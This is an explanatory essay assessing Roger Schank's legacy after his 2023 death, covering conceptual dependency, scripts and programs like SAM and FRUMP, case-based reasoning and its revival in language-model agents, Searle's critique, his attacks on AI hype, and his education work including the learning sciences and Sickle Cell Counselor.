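# Assessments of Roger Schank's legacy since his death in 2023

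## Schank's ideas and the people who assessed them

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who tried to make computers understand ordinary stories. His programs belonged to symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules. This approach later lost ground to systems that learn statistically from data. He also helped found the journal and society of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists and computer scientists. Later he turned to education and argued that people learn by trying things and failing, and learn very little from lectures. He died on 29 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people who wrote about him that February were looking back on one approach to machine language just as a very different one was becoming famous. Most of them admired his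 work but were more divided about him as a person. In 2026, the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein reopened the question of his character.

Schank earned a doctorate in linguistics at the University of Texas. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, he was a professor at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989. The directory entry *Schank, Roger C(arl)* specifies that he started at Stanford as a research associate and became a full professor at Yale only in 1976. At Yale he ran the artificial intelligence project and, from 1980 or 1981 (sources differ), chaired the computer science department. He co-founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and founded the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. In 1989 he moved to Northwestern, where Andersen Consulting paid for his Institute for the Learning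 Sciences. He also started several companies, including Cognitive Systems, Cognitive Arts and Socratic Arts, the last of which continued after his death.

### Conceptual dependency

Schank came to the problem of meaning through machine translation. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalled concluding that, because people can translate a thought from one language into another, the mind must hold meanings in a form that belongs to no language. Conceptual dependency was his notation for that form.

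*The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency*, a conference paper Schank wrote in 1975, argues that English words cannot be the building blocks of a representation of meaning, because a single word can mean several things and different words overlap in meaning. If memory stored sentences as people had worded them, it would have to keep checking whether a fact stored in one form was the same as a fact stored in another. Schank's solution was to allow each meaning exactly one form, so that all the ways of saying something would be represented identically.

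The notation describes an event by an actor, an act and a few slots for details such as the object and the recipient. The acts come from a fixed set, which Schank put at twelve. PTRANS is a change of physical location, INGEST is taking something into the body, MTRANS is the transfer of information, and ATRANS is the transfer of an abstract relationship such as possession or ownership. The table applies ATRANS to two sentences that mean the same thing and to a third with nearly the same meaning.

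| | John gave Mary a book | Mary received a book from John | Mary took a book from John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical subject | John | Mary | Mary |
| Act | ATRANS | ATRANS | ATRANS |
| Actor | John | John | Mary |
| Object | book | book | book |
| From | John | John | John |
| To | Mary | Mary | Mary |

"Gave" and "received" differ only in the top row, which shows grammar, and the notation omits grammar. "Took" describes the book moving between the same two people, but with Mary causing the transfer, and the notation includes that difference. Buying requires two ATRANS events, each causing the other, with money going one way and goods the other.

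The main attraction of the acts was that they reduced the number of rules needed to draw inferences. Without them, a programmer needs separate rules stating that people know what they have seen, what they have heard and what they have read. Seeing, hearing and reading are all cases of MTRANS, so one rule for MTRANS covers all three. The acts also helped with ambiguous words. "Take" in "take an aspirin" means INGEST and has nothing to do with possession, and a program by Schank's student Christopher Riesbeck identified that meaning by checking whether the sentence contained a medicine.

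Other researchers accepted the principle more readily than Schank's list of acts. Schank reported "a general uneasiness" about his particular set and expected a different one to emerge in time. Five years later he wrote that his group had cared more about whether the primitives were usable than whether they were ultimately correct, since a shared notation let many students write programs that could exchange data. But he had also wanted the notation to be psychologically right, which a usable notation need not be, and he admitted that he had no training in experiments and only his intuitions to go on.

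### Scripts and the restaurant

Schank's scheme represented some everyday verbs poorly. It reduced "drive" to changing location by applying force, which leaves out nearly everything people know about driving.

The group met a bigger difficulty when it moved from single sentences to whole texts. At first it linked sentences with causal chains, in which an act produces a state and that state makes further acts possible. Such chains can connect dropping a glass to its breaking, but they cannot connect walking into a restaurant to paying a bill, because no reader could work out the steps in between from the walking alone. Readers make the connection because they have encountered the whole sequence before. Schank therefore described scripts as prepackaged causal chains.

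*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the idea of scripts, along with SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that used them to understand stories. Scripts were as much the work of Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, as of Schank. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) called script theory a specific elaboration of the "frames" that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky had proposed shortly before the 1975 paper.

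A script is a stored sequence of the events that people expect in a familiar situation. Bower and colleagues laid out the restaurant script, adapting it from Schank and Abelson, in these parts:

- Roles: customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner.
- Props: tables, menu, food, bill, money and tip.
- Entry conditions: the customer is hungry and has money.
- Scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting, each of them a run of smaller actions. Ordering starts with picking up the menu and finishes with the cook preparing the food.
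- Results: the customer has less money and is no longer hungry, and the owner has more money.

They also supplied a story to go with it: "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lasagna. Later, he paid and left." The story leaves out John eating the lasagna, and a program like SAM fills in that gap.

The program first translates the first sentence into conceptual dependency, as a PTRANS of John to the inside of a restaurant. That fits the opening pattern of the restaurant script, so the program loads the script and puts John in the customer's role. Whether John walked or took the subway makes no difference, since the pattern doesn't specify how he got there. The second sentence fits the central event of the ordering scene, and "lasagna" goes into the slot for food. The third sentence fits events near the end of the script. The eating scene comes between ordering and paying, and the program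 copies its events into its record of the story, with John and the lasagna in the right slots: the cook made the lasagna, the waiter brought it, and John ate it. If someone asks what John ate, the program finds the answer in that record.

In one run, the researchers gave SAM a story in which John orders a lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. The story included neither eating nor a bill. SAM's summary was "John went to a restaurant and he ate a lobster", and when the researchers asked whether John had paid the bill, it answered that he had. SAM could also handle some visits that go wrong. From a story in which John sits down, gets mad and leaves, it produced a longer version in which no waiter had come to the table.

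An early version of SAM had only three regular scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and each allowed for only one main character. The restaurant script took up about 64,000 characters of disk storage but didn't cover fast-food counters. The program could add to a story only what a researcher had already put into the script.

Psychologists could separately test whether people carry scripts in their heads. Bower and colleagues had Stanford undergraduates list what people generally do on a familiar outing. Thirty-three students described a restaurant visit, and only four of the 730 actions they listed came from one person alone. In other experiments, people read stories built on such routines and later tended to "remember" actions that the routine implied but the story had left out, much as SAM filled such gaps. When a story gave the actions in the wrong order, readers tended to recall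 them in the usual one. This is decent evidence that people store routines and use them in reading, but the experimenters acknowledged that their sample was homogeneous, and the results do not show that the routines are stored in anything like conceptual dependency.

### Dynamic memory and case-based reasoning

Schank had trouble explaining one of these results, that readers confused stories about visiting the dentist with stories about visiting the doctor. If memory held a separate script for each, readers should have kept the stories apart. A single script for visits to any health professional would account for the confusion, but it would be an abstraction, and Schank had always supposed that scripts grew out of actual experiences. The same problem could also recur, since people might confuse the dentist's office with an accountant's. He even asked whether there was a dentist script at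 all.

Schank's answer was to break scripts into pieces and store them at several levels. The lowest level holds particular events, such as having a tooth out last Tuesday, and most of their detail soon fades. The next level holds what a person knows about dental visits in general, and a higher one holds knowledge that dentists and doctors share, such as what happens in waiting rooms. Schank used the term "memory organization packets", or MOPs, for the structures that draw on this material. A MOP helps a person understand an event as it happens and also stores the memory of it. Two events that use the same piece can therefore get mixed up later. SAM had not run into the problem because, as Schank conceded, AI programs of the time usually retained little.

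The theory of dynamic memory, which Schank set out in a 1982 book of that name, adds that such a memory reorganises itself when an expectation fails. A story in *Vale Roger Schank* (Quinn, 2023) illustrates this. Schank was surprised when he went to Legal Seafoods, a restaurant where customers at the time paid before the food came. Under the theory, his expectation that payment follows the meal failed, and he stored the memory of that meal at the point of failure. The next restaurant that asked for payment first would then remind him of Legal Seafoods, and after a few more he would form a new general expectation about restaurants of that kind. Quinn presents the meal as the origin of scripts, but Schank's own history of the idea traces them to the technical problem of connecting sentences, and the anecdote fits the theory of dynamic memory better.

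Case-based reasoning builds on this idea by solving a new problem through retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution. When a new situation reminds a person of an old one, the person also recalls what they did and how it turned out. They can then reuse what worked, change what does not fit and store the result as another case. Lockheed's CLAVIER, one of the first such systems in regular industrial use, worked out how to arrange parts in a large curing oven by starting from earlier loads. The designer of such a system still has to decide which features make cases similar, but does not have to write out a general theory of the subject.

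Schank's student Janet Kolodner built the early case-based reasoning system CYRUS (Computerized Yale Retrieval and Updating System) at Yale. Her doctoral thesis, *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory*, set it the goal of recalling past episodes as easily as people do. The episodes came from the life of Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state under President Carter, and CYRUS grouped them in categories much like Schank's MOPs. It retrieved them by reconstruction, working out what sort of occasion a question referred to and then searching that category. CYRUS handled the remembering part of case-based reasoning, and later programs added the adapting. Psychology did not yet offer a complete model of such a memory, so Kolodner filled the gaps by intuition. CYRUS showed that such a memory could run on a computer, but whether human memory has the same design was still an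 open question when the system was finished.

### Who assessed him, and from what position

The obituary with the widest reach was Steve Lohr's in *The New York Times*, published on 20 February 2023 as "Roger C. Schank, Theorist of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 76". Lohr wrote as a reporter who covered technology for the paper, while most of the others who marked Schank's death had worked with him, employed him or taken up his ideas. The obituary quotes a memorial website for Schank, but no copy of the site has surfaced, so the remarks are hard to check in context.

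In its notice, Northwestern Engineering, Schank's former employer, called him "a foundational pioneer" in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the learning sciences (the study and design of learning, drawing on cognitive science, computing and education research). The notice is a good source for dates, students and companies, but its judgement of him is less independent because he had trained a fair part of the faculty. It lists five Northwestern professors among his doctoral students, including Riesbeck, the colleague whose views on Schank it reports.

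*Our Founder, Roger Schank, Ph.D* is an undated tribute from his company, Socratic Arts, on a page with a 2024 copyright line. The company credits him with "giving birth to an entirely new field", the learning sciences, and promises to carry on his approach. It sells training built on that approach, so praising him also promotes its product.

The shortest of the institutional notices came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society in the field, which had made him a Fellow in 1990. AAAI wrote that he pioneered conceptual dependency theory and case-based reasoning, "both of which challenged cognitivist views of memory and reasoning". The sentence matches one in an older article about Schank in a user-edited online encyclopedia, including a parenthesis about natural language understanding. AAAI's count of his writings, "more than 125 articles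 and publications", also appears word for word in the Socratic Arts tribute. The notice shows that the society honoured him, but it is poor evidence that anyone there reassessed his work in 2023.

The individual tributes are more informal and mostly more revealing. Lipton (2023), a theoretical computer scientist who had been Schank's junior colleague at Yale, posted *Artificial Intelligence Just Lost a Leader* on 5 February. Schank had supported Lipton's case for tenure and later tried to recruit him to Northwestern. Lipton summarized Schank's research with a passage from the literary agent John Brockman, so the post's first-hand value lies in its account of life in the department. Two people who had known Schank replied to the post. One had been a friend since about 1970. The other, a former doctoral student who had left Yale in 1984 without writing a thesis, defended Schank's treatment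 of his students.

Among educators, Clark Quinn responded early, on 3 February. He writes about the design of learning, had met Schank at conferences over the years and had advised his company. He wrote as a fan, though he had found Schank irritating. His post dates the death to 2 February instead of 29 January, so it is safer as a record of what Quinn remembered than as a source of facts. Harold Jarche, who wrote *Farewell Roger Schank* (2023), had never met Schank but had used his ideas for some twenty years, at work and at home. A son of his took Schank's "Student's Bill of Rights" to school, where it failed to impress the teacher. Schank's widow, Annie, and a former president of Socratic Arts who had helped to start the company in 2002 thanked Jarche in the comments. Stephen Downes, who runs a newsletter on online learning, had not met Schank either. His link post, *Vale Roger Schank*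 (2023), consists mostly of Quinn's words, so the admiration on these three education blogs that week is closer to two independent opinions than to three.

None of these tributes from colleagues, educators and institutions mentions Epstein. In February and March 2026, newspapers in Evanston and Pittsburgh wrote about his emails with Schank.

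## How his work on language and memory was judged

*In memoriam*, another newspaper's reprint of Lohr's *New York Times* obituary, describes Schank's research as famous early on but later defeated. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that Schank "was required reading" when Pinker was a graduate student in the late 1970s. Lohr attributed the defeat first to hardware. Computers were big, slow and expensive, and programming them with Schank's ideas proved impractical. Progress eventually came from statistical pattern-matching, which used vast stores of data and very fast machines.

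Pinker's memory fits other accounts. In 1978 Schank debated Noam Chomsky, whose theories had reshaped American linguistics, at Tufts University. Lehnert, in *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, described the two positions as she had known them as a graduate student in Schank's lab. Chomsky wanted a formal theory of grammar, while Schank held that meaning drives language and wanted programs that worked. (She was not there and would not name a winner.)

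All this shows how prominent Schank was, but not whether he was right. Lohr's point about hardware is more relevant to whether he was right. If slow machines were the main obstacle, Schank was early, but faster machines would not have helped much if the problem was his method.

### Slow computers or hand-written knowledge

Hardware held the first programs back. Lehnert, who worked on SAM, the 1975 restaurant program, recalled that Yale's shared computer could run all of SAM only when nothing else was running. By the early 1990s, her personal computer had enough memory for 300 copies of it. But such programs still could not handle text that nobody had prepared for them, and she wrote that this problem had not "budged" in as much as fifteen years.

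The SAM team wrote its stories to fit what the program could do. They kept to the events in the script, used only words from a tiny vocabulary and phrased each sentence so that the sentence analyser could handle it. The only information SAM had about lobsters was that they are food.

FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program) is a fairer test, because Schank's student Gerald DeJong built it to read news that its programmers had never seen. In *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, DeJong (1979) complained that earlier systems handled little beyond the examples their builders had in mind, and that nobody had extended one far enough to make it practical. FRUMP had a "sketchy script" for each kind of news event, such as an earthquake or a kidnapping, that listed only the main things likely to happen. It used clues in the story to pick a script, predicted what facts would come next, and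 searched the text for words that fitted those predictions, ignoring the rest.

This made it fast. The stories that DeJong printed took about six to eight seconds of computing each, and FRUMP easily kept ahead of the United Press International news wire. On 5 April 1979 he ran it on the wire for 24 hours, with these results:

| Items on the wire | Number |
|---|---|
| All items | 368 |
| News stories that some script could in principle cover | 121 |
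| Stories for which FRUMP had the right script | 29 |
| Stories it processed correctly | 11 |

Fewer wire stories than usual suited scripts on 5 April, and FRUMP got 3% of all stories right. Normally about half suited scripts, and it got about 10% of all stories right. FRUMP was limited by its knowledge rather than by processing time. DeJong found that missing words caused the most errors, followed by missing scripts. The program had 48 scripts and a vocabulary of somewhat over a thousand words.

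FRUMP misread a story from March 1979 because its dictionary did not contain the word "pledged". In the story, Arab states had pledged money to help Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, fight off an invasion from Tanzania. FRUMP picked the script for fighting and got the invasion backwards, producing a summary in which Amin had sent troops into Tanzania and soldiers had been hurt. After the group added the word, FRUMP picked the script for giving aid and summarized the story correctly.

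DeJong did not think this was insurmountable. He thought the largest obstacle was the effort of adding four or five thousand more words. Schank's sponsors in the Defense Department wanted to use FRUMP, so they soon tested a similar idea. Schank (1991) recalled in *Where's the AI?* that his lab had to hire people to write knowledge into the program, and that after a year of this its robustness "had only improved slightly".

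He also remembered FRUMP succeeding on about 75% of the stories in its fifty or so domains, roughly twice the 38% that DeJong measured for stories where FRUMP had the right script. Schank may have been thinking of a later version or using a looser standard, but DeJong's figure is safer because it comes with the underlying counts.

Schank's company Cognitive Systems eventually got a relative of FRUMP into regular use at banks. The program, called ATRANS like the act in conceptual dependency, read messages about international money transfers. It covered one very narrow subject and took about thirty man-years to build, much of that spent on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. Schank concluded that real AI needed a huge amount of work that did not look like AI.

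The need to write knowledge by hand therefore explains the failures better than slow hardware does. Something close to a controlled comparison came in 1991, when Lehnert's group at the University of Massachusetts entered a government-backed contest in which fifteen laboratories built systems to extract facts from 100 unseen news texts about terrorism. Her system descended from the Yale work and did without elaborate grammatical analysis, as Schank had long recommended. It had the highest combined scores, but its dictionary had taken about 1,500 hours of skilled labour, and the students who built the system never wanted to do anything like it again.

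For the next contest, her student Ellen Riloff supplied a program that went through sample texts and proposed 1,356 dictionary definitions. A first-year student threw out the bad ones in less than eight hours, and the remaining definitions achieved 95% of the hand-made dictionary's performance. The same group was doing the same task, but most of the knowledge now came from data.

Late in life, Schank gave a different explanation, which also had nothing to do with hardware. His blog post *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015) blames the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when funding collapsed after companies had promised too much for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He wrote that his group had been making good progress until the money ran out. The loss of funding surely hurt, but it cannot explain why a year of paid coding barely improved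 FRUMP, and the contest that Lehnert's group entered shows that government interest in language programs had survived into the 1990s.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a script program could not be enough for understanding, even if the program, unlike FRUMP, never made a mistake. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) took Schank's story programs as its main example. In it, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those he receives. To people outside, his answers to questions about a story look like a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a script program does only what the man does.

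One reply to the Chinese room argument, which Searle attributed to Yale, was that putting the program in a robot that can see and move would give its symbols some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the robot's cameras would only bring more symbols into the room.

In his last decade, Schank claimed little understanding for his own programs. Schank (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described a program he was writing to hold conversations about medical matters, and said that it was not intelligent and "doesn't know what it is saying". He had always valued such programs mainly for what people learn about the mind by building them. Searle accepted computers as a research tool, but he denied that programs like SAM explained how people understand stories. Searle's argument applies equally to SAM and to large language models, so it gives no reason to prefer one approach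 to the other.

### Language models as a "partner technology"

Lohr ended by writing that ChatGPT had "no semblance of common sense or real-world understanding", and that computer scientists thought adding facts and structured reasoning might correct its mistakes and revive Schank's ideas. Kristian Hammond, a former student of Schank's who became an AI researcher at Northwestern, told him that Schank's work now had its "partner technology" in large language models, and that he expected this to become part of Schank's legacy.

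The remark about common sense dates from February 2023 and does not describe the models of late 2026. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, Schank imagined telling Watson, IBM's question-answering system, that he was worried and that a friend was buying a lot of sleeping pills. He was sure Watson would not recognize that suicide was the issue. Language models now routinely draw that kind of inference, and they can work for hours on programming and research tasks.

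Language models learn about restaurants without explicit scripts. Developers train them to predict text, and the text describes many restaurant visits. In 1991 Schank had dismissed a similar idea as the "magic bullet" view of AI, in which a machine becomes intelligent by making connections itself, without anyone representing knowledge explicitly. In the same essay he wrote that the AI was "in the size". He was right that programs had to know vastly more than SAM did, but he expected people to put the knowledge in. A language model may well have formed something like a restaurant script during training. If so, that would be evidence for his view of what understanding requires, but against his expectation that people would supply the knowledge.

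However, Hammond predicted a partnership, and researchers have built several. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a case memory to an agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search. After each task, the system leaves the language model unchanged and stores a record of the task, the plan and whether the plan worked. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the most useful records, failures as well as successes, and passes them to the planning model (GPT-4.1), which adapts them.

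The case memory raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the agent had practised on. With three attempts per question, the whole system reached 87.88% on the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark whose hardest questions can take up to fifty steps. The gain from cases is useful but modest compared with what the models and their tools seem to contribute.

The system follows the steps of case-based reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues credit to a 1994 paper by Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza. Its records contain no scripts, memory organization packets or conceptual dependency. It also finds relevant cases in ways that Schank's group never used. One version turns task descriptions into lists of numbers and compares them, and another uses a small neural network trained to predict which old cases will help.

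Schank thought people had to do this step, indexing. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), he described a program that would draw on thousands of videos of experts to tell a user the right story at the right moment. People first had to label each story by its points, goals and problems, and he wrote that "Only people can do this." *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), which traces a line of case-based systems back to CYRUS, treats indexing as the key to the theory of dynamic memory. Hammond was right that language models would give case-based reasoning a new use, but in *Memento* a learned method has replaced the indexing that Schank's side did by hand.

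Other recent work also draws on Schank only loosely. *CAST* (2026), a memory design for agents, cites Schank and Abelson's scripts as one of three common ways to divide up a story, but takes its own unit, the scene, from the theory of drama. By mid-2026 there was a small literature on combining case-based reasoning with language models, including *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) and *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). Schank's general idea of reasoning from remembered cases is plainly in use, but examples of anyone giving a language model his notation are much harder to find.

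Balogh (2026) tested Schank's notation directly, though without a language model, in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*. Balogh described each event by the facts that held before and after it. For example, John has the book, then Mary has the book. A program then searched for the set of operations that would describe a large number of events most compactly, and found close counterparts of four of Schank's acts: ATRANS, PTRANS, MTRANS and INGEST.

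Schank's full list of acts covered 81% of the artificial events in the test, but only 10% and 31% of the events in two everyday collections. The most common operations in the everyday data were changes in what people want, what they feel and what they are like, and Schank had no acts for these.

Both results should be discounted somewhat. Balogh generated the artificial events from templates he had already sorted largely by Schank's categories, so it is unsurprising that those categories reappeared in the results. The collection with the 10% score was designed to record what people want and feel after each event, so changes in wants and feelings are bound to be common in it. Even so, the list seems to have been too short for ordinary human affairs, and Schank had expected it to change.

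### Event scripts in the brain

The evidence that people have scripts has grown since the questionnaires and memory tests of the 1970s. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Event Scripts’ Structure Our Personal Memories* (2025) reported that neuroscientists had found "a rich library of neural scripts" by scanning people's brains while they watched films.

*Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory* describes one such experiment. ("Schema" is psychologists' general word for a stored pattern of this kind.) The researchers prepared sixteen stories of about three minutes each, half about eating at a restaurant and half about catching a flight. Some were film clips, including ones from *Mr. Bean* and *Pulp Fiction*, and an actor read the rest aloud. Every restaurant story went through the same four stages: going to a table, sitting with the menu, ordering and waiting, and eating.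 *Mr. Bean* and *Pulp Fiction* have little in common apart from that sequence, so if a brain region responds similarly to both, it may be responding to the routine.

Brain activity that seems to track a story's schema may also reflect its content. Restaurant stories contain meals and airport stories contain planes, and *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative* identifies such differences as a possible flaw in the earlier studies. The paper avoided this problem by using invented schemas built from fictional rituals, with each ritual appearing equally often in each schema. Activity in a wide range of brain regions still distinguished the schemas. Several of these regions, including the posterior medial cortex and the hippocampus, had also been identified in an earlier study of restaurants and airports by Baldassano, Hasson and Norman. The study of invented rituals is stronger evidence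 that the activity reflects schemas, because its content was balanced.

This is good evidence for Schank and Abelson's basic claim that people carry knowledge of how familiar events unfold, but it does not settle what form that knowledge takes. Different brain patterns for restaurants and airports would fit the complete scripts of 1975 and the smaller shared pieces of dynamic memory equally well.

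### His attacks on AI hype

Schank spent much of his last decade attacking the claims that companies and journalists made for AI. Quinn agreed with him, recalling that he "railed against AI hype, accurately of course". In a comment under Lipton's post, the former student who had left Yale without a thesis reported that Schank had answered "There's no such thing as AI" when someone recently asked him about the state of AI, and that he was unimpressed with the current systems.

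The obituary in the *Times* and the notices from Northwestern and AAAI leave all of this out. The omission is most noticeable in the *Times*, where Lohr ends with Hammond's hope of combining Schank's work with language models but gives no hint that Schank thought little of the technology.

Schank's own essays partly support the student's story. "I declare Artificial Intelligence dead," he wrote in 2014, but he was objecting to the name and to the ambition of building artificial people, and he still counted himself as working in the field. A year later he opened an essay with "Machines cannot think" and then insisted that his own story-telling program was AI. *Addressing the AI Hype* reprints ten questions that, by his account, anyone could answer easily and no computer could answer well. He hoped that someone would work out how to make a computer answer them, and wrote only that "AI isn't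 here yet". In an interview for Singularity Weblog's *The Call for a Storytelling Computer*, he called big data useful but "not intelligence". His line that there is no such thing as AI is best read as a blunt way of saying that nobody had yet built anything that deserved the name.

Schank was accurate, as Quinn thought, on some claims but not others. At a national AI conference in the early 1980s, he warned colleagues that ridiculous expectations would bring on an AI winter. One followed, though he had started his own company during the same boom. His complaint about Watson was also justified. In an IBM advertisement, the system told Bob Dylan that his songs were about how "time passes" and "love fades". Schank pointed out that many of them were protest songs, and that counting words would not reveal this because Dylan seldom named what he was protesting against.

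Schank ended *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, published in November 2015, with the forecast "AI winter is coming soon." Investment in AI and the ability of AI systems have both grown enormously since. In the same year, he judged that a household robot that could understand "Robot, you overcooked that again" was far beyond anyone's reach. Understanding the sentence is now the easy part of building such a robot. He recognized what companies were overselling at the time but predicted the progress of statistical methods poorly.

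## How his work on education and institutions was judged

Schank's record as a founder is easier to check than his forecasts, and it mostly holds up, though the tributes give him too much of the credit. He co-founded the Cognitive Science Society, but Northwestern Engineering and Socratic Arts both name him as the founder. Allan Collins, a psychologist who did some of the earliest work on tutoring programs at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, was the Society's first chair and a founding editor of the journal *Cognitive Science*. *In Memoriam: Allan Collins* (2026), Northwestern's own notice after Collins died in April 2026, calls him a co-founder of the Society.

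The Institute for the Learning Sciences (ILS) was more clearly his own. Andersen Consulting committed $30 million to it over ten years. Some 25 colleagues followed him there from Yale, and at its height it had 200 members. Programmers, graphic artists and content specialists worked full time beside professors and graduate students from computing, education and psychology, so it must have felt much like a software company. Two years in, Schank wrote that it was concentrating on educational software for businesses and schools.

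Schank's students may be the least disputed part of his legacy, whatever they thought of how he treated them. The five whom Northwestern lists are professors there. Among the others, Janet Kolodner went to Georgia Tech, Robert Wilensky went to Berkeley, Jaime Carbonell founded the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon, and Lawrence Hunter took AI methods into biology. Schank can't take credit for everything they did later, because a rich and famous laboratory attracts able people, but few AI researchers of his generation trained so many who went on to lead research groups.

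### Who founded the learning sciences

Socratic Arts' largest claim is that Schank gave birth to the learning sciences by founding the institute. The dates allow a rough test of this claim. Many of the dates below come from Pea and Linn (2020), *Personal Perspectives on the Emergence of the Learning Sciences*, a history by two people who took part.

| Year | Event | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
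| 1983 | Two federal grants to study what children learn from programming | Marcia Linn in California, Roy Pea in New York |
| 1986 | Berkeley meeting of 45 scientists, educators and technologists on research in science education | Linn as co-host |
| 1987 | Institute for Research on Learning | Xerox |
| 1987 | Paper on "cognitive apprenticeship" | Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman |
| 1989 | Institute for the Learning Sciences | Schank |
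| 1991 | *Journal of the Learning Sciences* | Kolodner as founding editor |
| 1991 | First international conference, in Evanston | ILS as host |
| 1992 | First doctoral programme in "learning sciences", at Northwestern | Pea as designer and first director |
| 2002 | International Society of the Learning Sciences | Christopher Hoadley, Kolodner and Timothy Koschmann |

People were doing this research before 1989, with grants, meetings and an institute, and some of their ideas are still in use. But nothing in the table before Schank's institute has the name "learning sciences", and within three years a journal, a conference and a degree all had it. Northwestern's notice for Collins dates the degree to 1991 and traces it to research at Schank's institute. It also says the institute "anchored" the field's development, which is a fairer verb than the one Socratic Arts chose.

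Pea and Linn are not neutral either, because they were writing about their own careers. They acknowledged that their account favours the American programmes they knew, but the grants and meetings they describe did take place.

Collins's career is hard to reconcile with the Socratic Arts version, because Schank could hardly have recruited a leading scholar of learning into a field that did not yet exist in some form. Collins was already an established figure when he joined the institute. Christopher Riesbeck, a former student of Schank's, said that the 1987 paper was one reason Collins was "an obvious hire", and that few people had "deeper or stronger roots" in the learning sciences and cognitive science. Schank and Collins did later develop the idea of "passion curricula" together, with the doctoral student Diana Joseph, and it became central to Collins's 2017 book *What's Worth Teaching*.

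Kolodner's part is harder to separate from Schank's. She edited the journal for 19 years and helped to found the international society, which was part of the slow work of establishing a discipline. Socratic Arts calls Schank "instrumental" in starting the journal, and he may have been. Kolodner had also learned her approach to memory in his laboratory, so some of what she built reflects his influence. But he didn't create the field alone. He gave it a base, a good deal of money and very probably its name, while other people did much of the research and most of the work of keeping the field going.

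### His case against lectures, memorization and tests

Ray Bareiss, who had worked with Schank at the institute, told the *Times* for its obituary that Schank objected to lectures, memorization and tests, and wanted people to learn by doing.

Schank made the longer argument in a technical report, *Goal-Based Scenarios* (1992). He wrote that small children learn to walk because there are places they want to go, and learn to talk because they want to communicate. They fail constantly and don't mind. When they start school at six, those goals give way to pleasing the teacher, avoiding ridicule and getting good grades. Schank blamed the need to rank students, which he argued leads schools to test whatever is easy to test and then teach what they test.

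This is also why he distrusted facts. In his account, a fact is often the summary of a case, meaning a story about something that happened. A student can report that Lincoln gave the Gettysburg Address in 1863 without understanding anything about the Civil War. Schank objected to lectures for a different reason: according to notes that Harold Jarche took from a 2010 presentation and included in *Farewell Roger Schank*, he held that people cannot follow a speaker and think about their own thoughts at the same time. All of these views rested on his theory of dynamic memory, since someone who has never tried something has few expectations about it that could fail.

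Schank wrote that the Pythagorean theorem and the proper use of gerunds were "not worth knowing", and that the very idea of a curriculum was wrong. He thought everyone did need practice in communicating, getting on with others and reasoning, which they would get by working in groups on real problems. In his view the subject hardly mattered, and a child who liked trucks could learn physics from them.

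The comparison with toddlers is the weakest part of Schank's argument. Nearly all children learn to walk and talk without lessons, but most do not learn to read that way, let alone do algebra. A student who has never heard of a theorem also can't look it up when a task calls for it. His point about facts is much stronger, because reciting a date is poor evidence of understanding, and one can accept that without giving up on curricula.

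Schank acknowledged that his remedy, learning by doing, was an old idea. In *What We Learn When We Learn by Doing*, Schank (1995) cited the philosopher John Dewey, who had written about it in 1916, and complained that it had received plenty of lip service and little action since. One practical reason he gave was that it is hard to say what "doing" history or literature would mean. Schools also lacked what he called "doing devices", which the institute's software was supposed to provide.

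### Sickle Cell Counselor

Schank's main design for such software was the goal-based scenario, a simulation in which learners acquire knowledge because they need it to complete a realistic task. The institute built one called Sickle Cell Counselor for the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago, and the Exploratorium's *Life Sciences* listing shows that the San Francisco museum had it as well. The visitor plays a genetic counsellor. The clients are couples who are thinking of having children and worry about sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Bell, Kedar and Bareiss (1994), in *Interactive Model-Driven Case Adaptation for Instructional Software Design*, divided the program into six phases:

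1. Problem: the clients appear on video and ask for advice, and the program tells visitors that they will be the counsellor.
2. Do: the visitor draws blood from each client with a simulated syringe, puts it in a test tube and runs laboratory tests. One of these, electrophoresis, separates the types of haemoglobin in the blood and so reveals which versions of the gene the client has. The visitor then works out the risk to the couple's children and can put questions to experts along the way.
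3. Decide: the visitor settles on what to tell the couple.
4. Communicate: the visitor tells them. In this program, deciding and telling happen in a single step.
5. Critique: the clients react, and their reaction serves as feedback on the advice.
6. Final: the clients come back "a year later" and talk about what they did and how it turned out.

In the second phase, the visitor works out the genetic risk using an animated Punnett square, a grid with one parent's two gene copies along the top and the other's down the side. If both parents carry one sickle cell copy and one normal copy, one of the four boxes contains two sickle cell copies and two boxes contain one, so each child has a one in four chance of the disease and a one in two chance of being a carrier. A lecture could cover this in five minutes, but Schank thought visitors would remember it better if a worried couple was waiting for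 the answer.

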